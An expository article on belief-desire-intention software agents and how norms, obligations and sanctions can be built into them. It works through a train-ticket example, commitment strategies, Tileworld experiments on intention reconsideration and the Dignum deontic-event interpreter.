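# Belief-desire-intention agents and norms: how obligations, rewards and penalties change what an agent believes, wants and intends

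## What a BDI agent is and what a norm adds

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it would like to achieve and what it has committed to doing. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described human practical reasoning in those terms in 1987, and programmers began building software based on it at about the same time. One early application was OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport when Rao and Georgeff (1995) described it in *BDI Agents*. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, other agents handled the landing sequence and the wind, and seventy or eighty agents could run at once.

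BDI agents often act among other agents, human or artificial, and are subject to norms. A norm is an explicit statement that an agent must, must not or may do something under stated conditions, such as the requirement that train passengers hold a ticket. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), value norms because they are flexible constraints. Agents usually follow them, which makes behaviour predictable, but can break them when following them would require too great a sacrifice. Their example is people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their family.

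The basic BDI model represents beliefs, desires and intentions, but not norms. In their survey *BDI Agent Architectures* (2020), de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan left out architectures with extra attitudes such as obligations, on the ground that these fall outside Bratman's original concept. So a designer who wants an agent to take norms into account has to decide where in the model they go.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

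At 8:10 a.m., a commuter believes that a train leaves at 8:24 and that the station is ten minutes away. She wants to be at her desk by nine, spend little and finish her coffee, but she probably can't do all three. Once she decides to take the 8:24, she thinks about how to catch it and no longer about whether to.

Her understanding of the timetable is a belief, and it may be wrong if the operator changed the times on Sunday. Each thing she would like is a desire. Catching the 8:24 becomes an intention once she has settled on it. An intention is a goal she has committed to, together with the plan she is carrying out.

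A BDI agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures named after mental states. Rao and Georgeff point out that beliefs can be stored as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The agent needs to store them because it can never observe the whole world at once. OASIS, for example, received wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places. Rao and Georgeff avoid the word "knowledge" because beliefs only have to describe the likely state of the world, and the assumptions behind them, such as that a sensor is accurate, are sometimes wrong.

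An agent can have many desires, and they can conflict. An air-traffic system may have instructions to land one aircraft at 19:00, to land another at 19:01 and to get as many aircraft as possible through the runway, but be unable to do all three. A goal is a desire that the agent has selected for pursuit, or an obligation that it has taken on. Including obligations matters for norms, because an agent can pursue a ticket it never wanted. Researchers use "goal" and "desire" loosely. De Silva and colleagues treat them as the same thing, while Winikoff and colleagues remark that the two concepts differ subtly.

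### The deliberation cycle

Practical reasoning has two parts. Deliberation settles what state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning settles how. A BDI agent does both inside a loop, the deliberation cycle, which an interpreter runs for as long as the agent exists. Rao and Georgeff wrote the loop as seven procedures, and de Silva and colleagues condense it to four. Put together, the two versions give these steps, here for an agent that travels to work as the commuter does:

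1. The agent perceives. New information joins a queue of events: the departure board shows a change of platform, or another agent sends a message. The queue also holds internal events, such as subgoals left over from the previous pass.
2. It revises its beliefs. The new platform replaces the old one in the belief store.
3. It generates options. For each event the interpreter searches the plan library, the agent's stock of ready-made plans, for plans that suit the event and the agent's current beliefs. Train and car may both come up as ways of getting to work. If the agent believes that the line is closed, the train does not.
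4. It filters the options into intentions. The agent adopts some options and leaves the rest. A plan that responds to an event from outside starts a new intention, and a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that the subgoal belongs to.
5. It executes one step of an intention. The step may be an action in the world, or it may post a subgoal, which comes back through the event queue on the next pass.
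6. It drops what is finished or hopeless: desires that have come true, intentions it has satisfied, desires it now takes to be impossible and intentions it can no longer carry out.

Then the loop starts again. The agent executes one step at a time and looks at the world between steps, so unlike an agent that runs each plan straight through, it can react to an inspector who boards halfway through the journey.

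Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that the loop in its pure form was an idealisation. It assumes that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions contain all their own logical consequences, which no program can compute, and it does not guarantee that the agent will choose in time. The working systems of the period, the Procedural Reasoning System and its successor dMARS, simplified it. They stored beliefs as plain facts about the present, with no "if" or "or". Programmers wrote the options in advance as plans, and the system kept each intention as a stack of plans in progress.

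This made the agents fast but short-sighted. Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms still do not provide look-ahead, which would let an agent check, before choosing a course of action, whether it ends in a state the agent ought to avoid. Riding a train without a ticket is such a state. An agent that picks its plans by matching them against current facts does not foresee the fine unless somebody adds that ability.

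### What a plan looks like

Many BDI programs use AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, or Jason, a widely used platform that runs an extended version of it. A plan in that style for a journey by train could read:

```
+!travel_to(Place) : line(Place, Line) & running(Line)
   <- !at(station);
      board(Line);
      ride_to(Place).
```

The part before the colon is the triggering event. An exclamation mark means a goal and a plus sign means that something is added, so `+!travel_to(Place)` is the event of acquiring the goal to travel somewhere. Words that start with a capital letter are variables. If the agent acquires the goal `travel_to(work)`, `Place` takes the value `work` throughout the plan.

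The context condition is the part between the colon and the arrow, and the interpreter checks it against the agent's beliefs. This one holds if the agent believes that some line serves the destination and is running. If the belief store contains `line(work, north)` and `running(north)`, the condition holds and `Line` takes the value `north`.

The rest is the body, a sequence of steps. The subgoal `!at(station)` posts a new event, and the agent must find another plan, perhaps one for walking, to reach the station. `board(north)` and `ride_to(work)` are actions. When the last action has succeeded, the intention is complete and the agent goes back to waiting for events.

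A new belief can also trigger a plan. In the tutorial for Jason, an agent named Bob has a plan that begins `+happy(bob)`, without the exclamation mark that would indicate a goal. When another agent tells Bob that he is happy, Bob adds this to his beliefs, which triggers the plan and creates a goal to say hello. A fact that arrives from outside can therefore give an agent a new goal, and that fact can be an obligation.

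BDI agents typically deliberate little when choosing among plans. When several plans have the same trigger, Bob uses the first one whose context condition holds. According to de Silva and colleagues, the choice in many BDI languages is either arbitrary or follows the order in which the programmer wrote the plans, and changing it means rewriting part of the interpreter or adding a layer of reasoning about plans. Price, speed and risk don't affect the choice unless the programmer includes them. If no plan applies, the goal fails. In one version of the tutorial's example, Bob has no plan for speaking on Mondays, so he falls silent on the first Monday and stays silent for good because nothing posts the goal again.

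The travel plan above does not mention a ticket, so the agent boards without one. It has no record that a ticket is required, and Winikoff and colleagues describe this behaviour as unknowing violation.

A programmer could make the agent buy a ticket on every trip by inserting one line, `!have(ticket)`, before the boarding step. But the programmer would then have made the decision to comply, and the agent would still have no record of the requirement. It could not compare the price of a ticket with the risk of a fine, and it would keep buying tickets even after the city made the trains free. An explicit norm gives the agent a requirement it can reason about.

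### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in three deontic (duty-related) kinds. An obligation states what an agent must do or bring about, a prohibition states what it must not, and a permission states what it may. Agent designers focus mostly on obligations and prohibitions. Winikoff and colleagues leave out permissions because permissions do not constrain behaviour.

They also separate norms by origin. Social norms grow out of repeated behaviour and fade when nobody behaves that way any more. Legal norms are explicit from the start because someone lays them down for a group. Work on multi-agent systems, in which several such programs interact, mostly deals with legal norms. The designer writes them into the system, and the agents only have to work out how a norm should affect their conduct. An agent may still disregard a norm it comes across. An agent adopts a norm when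 it accepts that it should consider the norm in its own decisions, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to comply.

A norm also has a normative state, a status that changes over time. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, define the states for an obligation with four components: the agent who bears it, a condition that must keep holding for the obligation to remain in force, the goal the agent has to achieve, and a deadline. For the ticket, these could be the passenger, her travelling by train, her having a ticket, and the moment of boarding. The obligation begins as active when its triggering circumstances arise. If she has a ticket before she boards, it becomes fulfilled. If she boards first, it becomes unfulfilled, meaning she has violated it. If she decides to walk instead, the condition no longer holds and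 the obligation becomes inactive without having been fulfilled or violated.

That last state lets an agent avoid a norm's burden without violating the norm. The agent can sometimes reach it by choosing a plan to which the norm doesn't apply.

### Sanctions, regimentation and regulation

A sanction is a reaction to an agent's complying with a norm or violating it. Positive sanctions are called rewards and negative ones penalties. A penalty can repair a fault rather than impose a fine. Yan and colleagues applied their design to a laboratory plant that fills yoghurt bottles, where an agent controls each valve. When a valve agent's record of filling bottles correctly falls below a threshold, the penalty adjusts the agent's estimate of the flow rate. After three violations in a row, the penalty requires the agent to start the valve's self-cleaning procedure.

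When an agent violates a norm, someone has to apply the penalty. In a small program by Yan and colleagues, an agent called alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If she fails, and no emergency excuses her, the program derives the fact that she owes a fine. Deriving that fact doesn't collect the fine, so a further norm obliges another agent, bob, to apply it within two seconds. If he fails, he becomes liable to removal from the system. Winikoff and colleagues observe more generally that the penalty clause of a norm is usually a norm itself, and that this chain of norms ends only where somebody can force the punishment on the violator.

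There are two ways to enforce a norm. Regimentation makes violation impossible, as when a station installs a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. Regulation leaves violation possible but attaches sanctions to it, as when a station has an open platform and occasional inspectors. Yan and colleagues criticize regimentation for limiting the agents' autonomy. Another drawback is that a gate stops a passenger hurrying to a hospital without a ticket, just as it stops a fare dodger.

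An agent's own design can also prevent violations. In NoA, an agent architecture of the early 2000s, filters remove every action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. An agent that has adopted a norm against travelling without a ticket therefore cannot do so, even where there is no barrier or inspector. When a designer describes an agent as norm-aware, it is worth checking whether the agent can violate its norms or is built so that it cannot.

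### The ticket norm in five parts

A sentence such as "passengers need a ticket" leaves a good deal open, and a program needs the gaps filled. The usual format comes from political science, where Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), proposed a syntax for the statements that structure human institutions. Its name, ADICO, stands for the five parts: attributes, deontic, aim (the I is its second letter), condition and "or else". The ticket norm, as Winikoff and colleagues parse it, comes out like this:

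| Part | What it specifies | In the ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | who is subject to the norm | a passenger of public transport |
| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | the action or state in question | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when the norm applies | when riding public transport |
| Or else | what follows a violation | pay a fine |

The norm applies to an agent only when the attributes and the condition both hold, so it does not apply to a member of staff on the train or to a passenger who has stayed at home. The aim may be an action, such as buying a ticket, or a state, such as having one. If the aim is having a ticket, a passenger whose employer gave her a season ticket complies without doing anything.

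Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five parts a rule and use "norm" only for statements that lack the "or else". Writers on agents use "norm" for both.

### The fare example

One small case makes it possible to compare designs that otherwise have little in common. The scenario is an adaptation of the one in Winikoff and colleagues, whose agent can get to work by walking, sharing a ride, driving or taking public transport, with the ticket norm attached to the last. The adaptation keeps only the train. The figures are constructed, describe no real railway and share one arbitrary unit:

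| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Price of a ticket | 3 |
| Fine for travelling without one | 60 |
| Chance of an inspection on a given trip | 10% |
| Cost of arriving late | 4 |

The passenger is a BDI agent without a ticket. It wants to be at work on time and keep its money, and it has a plan for taking the train like the one above. It pays the fine if an inspector comes and it has no ticket, and pays nothing if no inspector comes.

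On a calm day, the agent has time to buy a ticket before the train leaves, so it can comply and still be punctual. On a rushed day, it can be punctual only by boarding without a ticket, because buying one means missing the train and taking the next.

Expressing lateness in the same unit as money is convenient but debatable. Some designs need figures such as the 60 and the 10% to make decisions, while others need only a ranking of motives. The figures are also beliefs, so an agent may think inspections are rarer than they are, or may not know that the norm exists.

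A designer can store the ticket norm among the agent's beliefs, let it compete with the agent's desires when the agent filters its options, or write its requirements into the plans. The choice affects what the passenger does on the rushed day, when the norm conflicts with the wish to be punctual. The two questions for each design are therefore where the norm enters the cycle and whether the agent can still break it.

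## Why an agent keeps its intentions, and when it should drop them

Once the commuter has decided to take the 8:24, she stops asking whether she should. An agent that strictly followed decision theory would keep calculating the expected value of every available action from its beliefs and desires and choosing the action with the highest value. Bratman (1987) started from the observation that people settle questions about the future in advance and then reason from the answers. He treated the resulting intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires.

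### What an intention adds to a desire

Bratman's case rests on how intentions affect later reasoning, and Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, identifies their main properties. First, an intention gives the agent a problem to solve. Someone who intends to catch the 8:24 has to work out how to reach the station in time, which someone who would merely like to catch it need not do. Second, an intention rules out other intentions that the agent believes conflict with it. The commuter can want both to catch the train and to finish her coffee at home, but she cannot intend both while she believes that they clash. Third, an intention survives setbacks. If she finds one station entrance locked, she tries another, as long as she still believes that she can catch the train.

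Velleman and Ridge deny that intentions are a separate kind of state. They hold that an intention is a complex of beliefs and desires, though not identical to any single desire. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, replies that a programmer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because intentions and mere desires plausibly do different jobs in the program, which is enough reason to store them separately. This reply works for software, but it also means that a successful BDI program is not evidence about what human intentions consist of.

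### A design for agents with limited time

The stability of an agent's intentions matters because deliberation takes time. The longer an agent weighs its options, the more likely it is that the world changes and undermines the assumptions it started from. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, thought existing research had mostly overlooked this. Decision theorists took the list of options as given, and AI planning programs typically relied on the world not changing while they planned. The 1988 design uses the agent's existing plans to limit further deliberation.

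An agent who has planned to attend a meeting thinks about how to get there, ignores options that would keep her away, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Planning saves her effort only if her plans are fairly stable. Her plans also have to be partial, because she can't foresee every detail. She may decide to buy a book and leave the route to the shop and the choice of credit card for later. Leaving details open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all her cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy it.

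In the design, two components generate options. A means-end reasoner produces ways of completing the plans the agent already has, and an opportunity analyzer responds to changes in the world, which may help satisfy a desire or lead to something the agent wants to avoid. A compatibility filter then checks every option against the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates by weighing the compatible options against one another, and by default ignores the incompatible ones.

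The filter has to use less computation than the deliberation it saves, so Bratman and colleagues accept that it may let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or block some that don't. One version that needs little computation checks only whether two actions overlap in time and place.

An agent that never considered options incompatible with its plan would have to keep its first plan. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent does consider such an option. Triggering the override only makes the agent reconsider its plan, and it may well decide to keep it.

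In the fare example, on the day the passenger is rushed, she may already intend to take the next train when she notices the ticket machine. Buying a ticket would make her miss the train, so the option fails the filter and she boards without weighing the fine. She will weigh it only if the designer made something like "this could cost me 60" an override condition.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on regardless. They illustrate both with a repair robot, Rosie, who arrives at a faulty computer terminal intending to replace its picture tube:

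| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | She turns it up and saves a tube. Caution pays. |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | She repairs it, but the decision took more effort than it was worth. |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | She replaces it as planned and has wasted time. |
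| A spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | No | Boldness pays. |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare with hers | No | She misses a cheap improvement. |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | No | Boldness pays. |

No override can get all six cases right. If one fired only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, deliberation would be redundant, because the agent could switch plans whenever the override fired. A designer can only tune the override to the job. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, even though she will sometimes waste time. She should fit the tube she brought if one spare is much like another.

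The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky presented in 1987, put part of this into practice. *Planning Agents* counts it as the first implemented BDI architecture, and Bratman and colleagues cite it as a system that acts on partial plans. With the travel plan shown earlier, such a system would wait until it reached the subgoal of getting to the station before looking for a way there, so it could choose based on its beliefs at that point. According to de Silva and colleagues, a PRS programmer could also give a goal a failure condition, under which the agent should treat the goal as unachievable or irrelevant and drop it.

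The filter override was less influential. Cariani notes that much of the later BDI work did without it, and that Michael Wooldridge explicitly left it out of his textbook account of BDI agents.

### Possible worlds for belief, goal and intention

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised parts of Bratman's theory in 1990, defining intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and goals over time. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead gave intention equal standing with beliefs and goals. They represent a possible world as a tree with a single past and a branching future, where each branch is a course of events that the agent can choose.

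Rao and Georgeff's logic represents an agent's uncertainty as differences between trees. If the commuter is unsure whether the 8:24 is running, she has one tree in which it runs and another in which it doesn't, and each contains branches for walking to the station, taking the car and staying at home. Rao and Georgeff compare this to a decision tree, in which some forks represent chance and others choice. Their logic turns the chance forks into separate worlds and keeps the choice forks as branches within each world.

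An agent believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds that the agent considers possible. The statement may be about options. For example, the commuter believes that she can be at work by nine if every world she considers possible has at least one branch on which she gets there by then. Likewise, a statement is a goal if it is true in all the agent's goal worlds, and an intention if it is true in all its intention worlds.

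Two conditions tie the sets together. For every belief world there must be a goal world that is a sub-world of it, meaning the same tree with some branches cut away and the facts along the remaining branches unchanged. For every goal world there must be an intention world that is a sub-world of it in turn. The agent goes from what it thinks possible to what it wants by pruning branches, and then from what it wants to what it will try to do by pruning more. With `E◊p` for "on at least one branch, p eventually comes true", it follows that:

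```
GOAL(E◊p)   → BEL(E◊p)
INTEND(E◊p) → GOAL(E◊p)
```

An agent cannot have a goal that it believes it cannot achieve, and it can only intend what is already one of its goals. Desires don't have to meet these conditions. To have a goal, the agent only has to believe that it can succeed, not that it will.

Under a further axiom, an agent that intends to perform a basic action next performs it, though the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. Another axiom rules out endless procrastination by requiring the agent to eventually give up every intention.

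### Three commitment strategies

The conditions so far concern a single moment. For how long an intention lasts, Rao and Georgeff define three strategies, which differ only in what permits the agent to let go. In the formulas, `A` means "on every branch" and `U` means "until":

```
blind:         INTEND(A◊p) → A( INTEND(A◊p) U  BEL(p) )
single-minded: INTEND(A◊p) → A( INTEND(A◊p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(E◊p)) )
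open-minded:   INTEND(A◊p) → A( INTEND(A◊p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(E◊p)) )
```

A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. If the commuter were blindly committed, she would still intend to catch the 8:24 after watching it leave without her. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes that success is possible, so she would give up once she saw the train leave. An open-minded agent drops an intention when it no longer has the goal, for instance when the commuter's employer calls to give her the day off. It also drops intentions it believes are impossible to achieve, since an agent must believe that its goals are achievable.

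Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Like many commuters, such an agent can decide not to go to work after all, but while it is going, it doesn't reconsider whether to take the train or the car.

They prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because one axiom requires the agent to give up every intention eventually, and blind commitment lets it do so only when it believes it has succeeded. The proof doesn't require the agent to act on its intention, a weakness they acknowledge. A better theorem covers a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs. This agent will come to believe that it has reached its goal, and if its beliefs are also true, it will have reached it.

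### Foreseeing is not intending

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain that it will hurt, without intending the pain. A logic of intention should not imply that she intends it. Cohen and Levesque's logic had trouble with such cases because it required every goal world to be one of the agent's belief worlds, so anything the agent believed to be inevitable was true in all its goal worlds and automatically counted as a goal. Rao and Georgeff point out that believing the earth is round should not be enough to give someone the goal that it be round.

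Their own logic requires every belief world to have a matching goal world, but not the reverse. The patient may therefore have an extra goal world, matching none of her belief worlds, in which the dentist fills the tooth and it doesn't hurt. Because pain is absent from that world, it is not one of her goals, and the same reasoning applies to intentions. She still believes that the filling will hurt, and can use that belief when she decides to bring a strong painkiller.

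The same distinction applies to a passenger who boards without a ticket so that she won't be late. She foresees that she will violate the norm and may have to pay a fine, but she intends only to be on time. If she also intended to be fined, she would have to look for an inspector and, if she didn't find one, try again on the next train. The operator does not need to consider her intentions, because her obligation is unfulfilled once she boards without a ticket.

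### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How readily an agent should reconsider its intentions is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying it. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles, and earns points by sliding tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear during a run, so a plan to fill one can become pointless, or a better hole can appear nearby.

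Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, varied how fast a simplified version of Tileworld changed and how often the agent reconsidered its intentions. As Cariani describes the agents, the cautious one deliberated afresh at every tick, an intermediate one after a fixed number of ticks, and the bold one only after completing its current intention. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering decisions they had already made, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

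Martha Pollack, who had helped design both the filter and the Tileworld, then repeated the work in a richer version of the Tileworld. Her agent had to monitor its fuel, could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes, and could build stockpiles of tiles. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, she compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. She measured effectiveness by the agent's normalised score.

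More committed agents tended to do better, though the difference between the most and the least committed was not enormous and depended on how fast the world changed. The t statistic, which measures the difference relative to the variation between runs, was 1.1 in the slowest world, rose to 7.0 at a rate of change of 20, and fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60. The difference was statistically significant at every rate tested except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied a lot because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task, and in the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

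Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity does more harm.

Pollack's experiments, like Kinny and Georgeff's, showed that commitment can help an agent, but the results differed for very fast worlds. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did better than their bold ones there, whereas in Pollack's experiments the advantage of commitment shrank but never reversed. The difference may come from how commitment worked in each set of experiments. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents ignored everything until they had finished, while Pollack used the original kind of filter, which still lets an agent respond to an option important enough to trigger the override. Pollack notes that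 her finding holds only within the range of speeds she tried.

### Deciding when to decide again

Reconsidering at fixed intervals is a crude policy because it ignores what has changed. Pollack and Ringuette's original agent used a better rule, reconsidering when a new hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. With a margin of 3, an agent on its way to a 5-point hole would ignore a 7-point hole but consider a 9-point one.

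The rule depends on the Tileworld's points, and it can be wrong even there. For example, an agent that needs only a few more points to reach a target should prefer a small hole nearby to a large one far away. One could generalise the rule by comparing how desirable the two options are overall, but Cariani objects that working this out is what deliberation does, so the agent would have to deliberate to find out whether to deliberate.

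Schut and colleagues tried to avoid this with rough estimates. Their Tileworld agent divides its average distance from the squares of the grid by the number of holes it believes have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than the distance to the hole it is heading for, it keeps going. For example, an agent five steps from its hole and an average of eight steps from the grid's squares would keep going after one new hole (8/1 = 8, which is more than 5) but reconsider after two (8/2 = 4, which is less than 5). Cariani doubts that these are good estimates, since they ignore how much the new holes are worth and how near they are.

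Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider an intention when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. On the rushed day, the passenger would need some thought to estimate her chances of meeting an inspector, but the fine is printed on the platform wall. A fine of 60, compared with a ticket price of 3, could be enough to make her reconsider, though she might still board.

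Most reconsideration does not result from reflection, and Bratman regards an instance of reconsidering, or of failing to, as rational if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have. For humans, he limits how far good consequences can justify sticking to a plan, but he conjectures that a more thoroughly consequentialist standard may suit artificial planners. Under that standard, a designer can judge an override by how well the agent does with it over many runs, which is what the Tileworld experiments measured.

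All of this assumes that deliberation takes considerable time or computation. Pollack and Ringuette conceded that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple, and faster computers make that true of more tasks. Cariani answers that many planning problems are too open-ended for brute computation, such as when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a half-written script.

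### The standard objections

The most persistent complaint about the BDI model is that its logic is very different from the programs called BDI agents. The logic also gives agents unlimited powers of inference. Rao and Georgeff mention a different semantics that would partly fix this, but they keep the traditional one. They also leave out how an agent forms intentions.

Khan attributes most of the gap to how programming languages represent goals. Many languages treat a goal as a procedure to run, whereas the logic treats it as a state to bring about. A program that stores only the procedure has no record of why it runs it. It cannot determine whether the plan worked, because a plan can finish without achieving its purpose, or fail while the purpose is still achievable by other means.

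De Silva and colleagues observe that procedural goals generally don't depend on the agent's beliefs, so no change of belief leads the agent to drop them. Suppose a passenger has the procedural goal of buying a ticket, and a colleague hands her a spare one on the way to the machine. She still buys another unless the programmer thought of this case. A single-minded agent with the goal of having a ticket would stop once it believed it had one.

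Later languages, including GOAL and 2APL, represent goals as states, and programmers can get a similar effect in Jason by writing plans in certain patterns. This partly answers the objection. But when Khan surveyed such languages in 2007, many still had no formal semantics for these goals, and they often did not require an agent's plans to be consistent with them.

Critics also object that people write the plans by hand, so an agent can only be as resourceful as its programmer. But ready-made plans save time, and Khan notes that they make these systems practical. An agent that had to work out a route to the station from scratch might miss its train. The drawback is that an agent may face a situation it has no plan for, as Bob, the agent in the Jason tutorial, did on Mondays.

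The classic designs don't learn, either. In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. That would improve the agent's timing in reconsidering its intentions, but it would not give the agent new plans. Learning came into BDI agents only as an addition to the basic model.

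Even without these faults, a BDI agent would have no reason to buy a ticket just because the rules require one. In the 1988 design, an option comes up either as a means to something the agent already intends or as a response to an opportunity or a threat. In the 1991 logic, a goal is by definition a desire the agent has chosen, and the commitment strategies let the agent drop an intention because it has succeeded, success has become impossible or its goals have changed. Neither includes obligations imposed by others. The passenger can believe that she must hold a ticket, and she can treat the fine as a threat. But if the operator dismissed all its inspectors, the fine would no longer be a threat, and her belief, though still true, would give her no reason to buy a ticket.

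## Norms as beliefs and events: the Dignum interpreter and JaCaMo

When a new belief enters a BDI interpreter's event queue, the event triggers a plan. A designer can use the same mechanism for norms. The agent stores the norm as a belief, and when the norm's condition comes true, the interpreter posts an event that a plan can respond to. *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) proposed an interpreter that works this way.

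They kept norms out of the agent's fixed code because circumstances can make a norm obsolete and because an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. Norms also resemble beliefs in that an agent can be mistaken about which ones apply to it. The interpreter, however, takes the set of norms as fixed in advance and does not cover how an agent learns of a new one.

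### Social norms and obligations

If everyone in an office starts work at nine only because they have just taken their children to school, the nine o'clock start is just a fact about them, and it may lapse in the school holidays. If they regard nine as the standard, they will come in at nine during the holidays too, since common hours make meetings easier to plan. Nobody directly punishes people who ignore the standard, though someone who always arrives at ten may slowly lose status. If the employer makes nine o'clock a rule and docks an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times without good reason, the employees have an obligation to start at nine.

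Dignum and colleagues use "norm" only for a standard whose violation is not punished, which is the social norm introduced earlier. They use "obligation" for a requirement with a definite punishment. The ticket requirement is an obligation in their terms, because a passenger without a ticket owes a fine.

Dignum and colleagues think that agents rarely decide whether to meet an obligation only by comparing the likely punishment with the burden of complying, because a decent society also has a social norm of meeting one's obligations. A passenger who accepts that norm has a reason to buy a ticket besides avoiding the fine, though the fine may be high enough to persuade even a passenger who rejects the norm.

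### Ranking possible worlds

The formal definitions rank possible worlds, using a logic that Dignum and colleagues adapted from Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan. For social norms, each world has a number for its worth to the society. For obligations, the number is the cost of the punishment an agent incurs by failing another agent, and worlds with less punishment rank higher. The definition has the same form in both cases. For an obligation, with `p` for having a ticket and `q` for riding the train, it is:

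```
O(p | q)  ≡  (p ∧ q) ≻ (¬p ∧ q)  ∧  Ideal(p | q)
```

The left side means "if q, the agent ought to bring about p". On the right, the comparison requires every possible ride with a ticket to rank above every possible ride without one, and `Ideal(p | q)` requires all the best rides to be with a ticket. The second condition matters if the operator has stopped selling tickets. The comparison then holds trivially because no ride with a ticket is possible, but the best possible rides are ticketless, so `Ideal` fails and the passenger has no obligation.

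The ranking reflects the size of a punishment but not its likelihood. A passenger who rides without a ticket and meets no inspector pays nothing. If a designer gave that ride a punishment cost of zero, it would rank equally with a ticketed ride, and the formula would no longer yield an obligation. The fine therefore has to count against every ticketless ride, even when nobody collects it.

Each obligation also specifies the agent to whom it is owed and the society that enforces it. Obligations from different sources may conflict, so an agent can owe one thing to Bill and the opposite to Chris, although it cannot owe both to Bill.

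### From a norm to an event

Dignum and colleagues want an agent to decide, for reasons, whether to obey a norm. They therefore reject a filter that deletes every goal that would violate a norm, because the agent would then obey whenever it could. They also don't want a norm to become an intention automatically. If a university department has a norm of attending the weekly seminar, a lecturer who is obliged to make a telephone call at that hour should be able to miss the seminar.

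Their alternative is the deontic event. If an agent has the obligation `O(p | q)`, the interpreter posts the event `O(p)` on the queue only when the agent comes to believe `q`. The agent then looks for a plan with that trigger, as it would for any other event. The obvious plan has "achieve p" as its body, but the programmer can write a different one. For example, an unscrupulous agent might respond to a burdensome obligation with a plan to leave the country.

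The agent may also do nothing about the event because the obligation conflicts with another norm or with something it already intends. Dignum and colleagues mention that an agent also might not follow a norm because it has not adopted the norm or because it judges that following the norm would defeat the norm's purpose, but their interpreter does not handle these two cases.

### Norms about the agent's own intentions

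An agent named Al is obliged to do a task for Bob. Under a social norm, Al should also tell Bob if he does not intend to do it. Whether this norm applies depends on Al's own intentions, which causes a timing problem.

The condition becomes true only after Al has decided against the task, so an ordinary deontic event would arrive one pass of the loop too late. If the task is trivial, Al may drop it without much thought. On the next pass he finds that he ought to tell Bob but can't reach him, and that his silence will make him look unreliable. If he had considered this beforehand, he might have done the task.

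Dignum and colleagues therefore add potential deontic events, which are events that would arise if the agent made a certain choice. The interpreter works them out before the agent chooses. After setting up its initial state, it repeats these steps:

1. `event-selector` takes the most important events from the queue. The Procedural Reasoning System and dMARS take one event at a time, but this version can take several.
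2. `potential-event-closure` is the new step. It repeatedly applies the norms about the agent's own intentions and adds the deontic events that could follow from the agent's choice.
3. `option-generator` looks for plans that respond to these events. In the standard loop an option is a single plan. Here it is a set of plans that the agent could intend together, so two incompatible plans never belong to the same option.
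4. `deliberate` chooses one of the sets, using the rankings of norms and obligations.
5. The remaining procedures, `update-intentions`, `execute`, `get-new-external-events`, `drop-successful-attitudes` and `drop-impossible-attitudes`, work as they do in the standard loop.

For example, suppose Al owes one task to his boss, Bob, and another to a co-worker, Chris, and cannot do both. Without the norm about telling people when he won't do their tasks, he has three options: Bob's task, Chris's task or neither. With the norm he has eight, because he can also choose whether to tell each person he lets down. Al ranks obligations to his boss above obligations to co-workers, so he does Bob's task and tells Chris he won't do the other.

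Suppose the organisation also has a norm of meeting one's obligations to colleagues who are under severe stress, as Chris is. If nothing determines whether this norm outranks the obligation to a boss, Al may help either Chris or the boss and still count as socially responsible.

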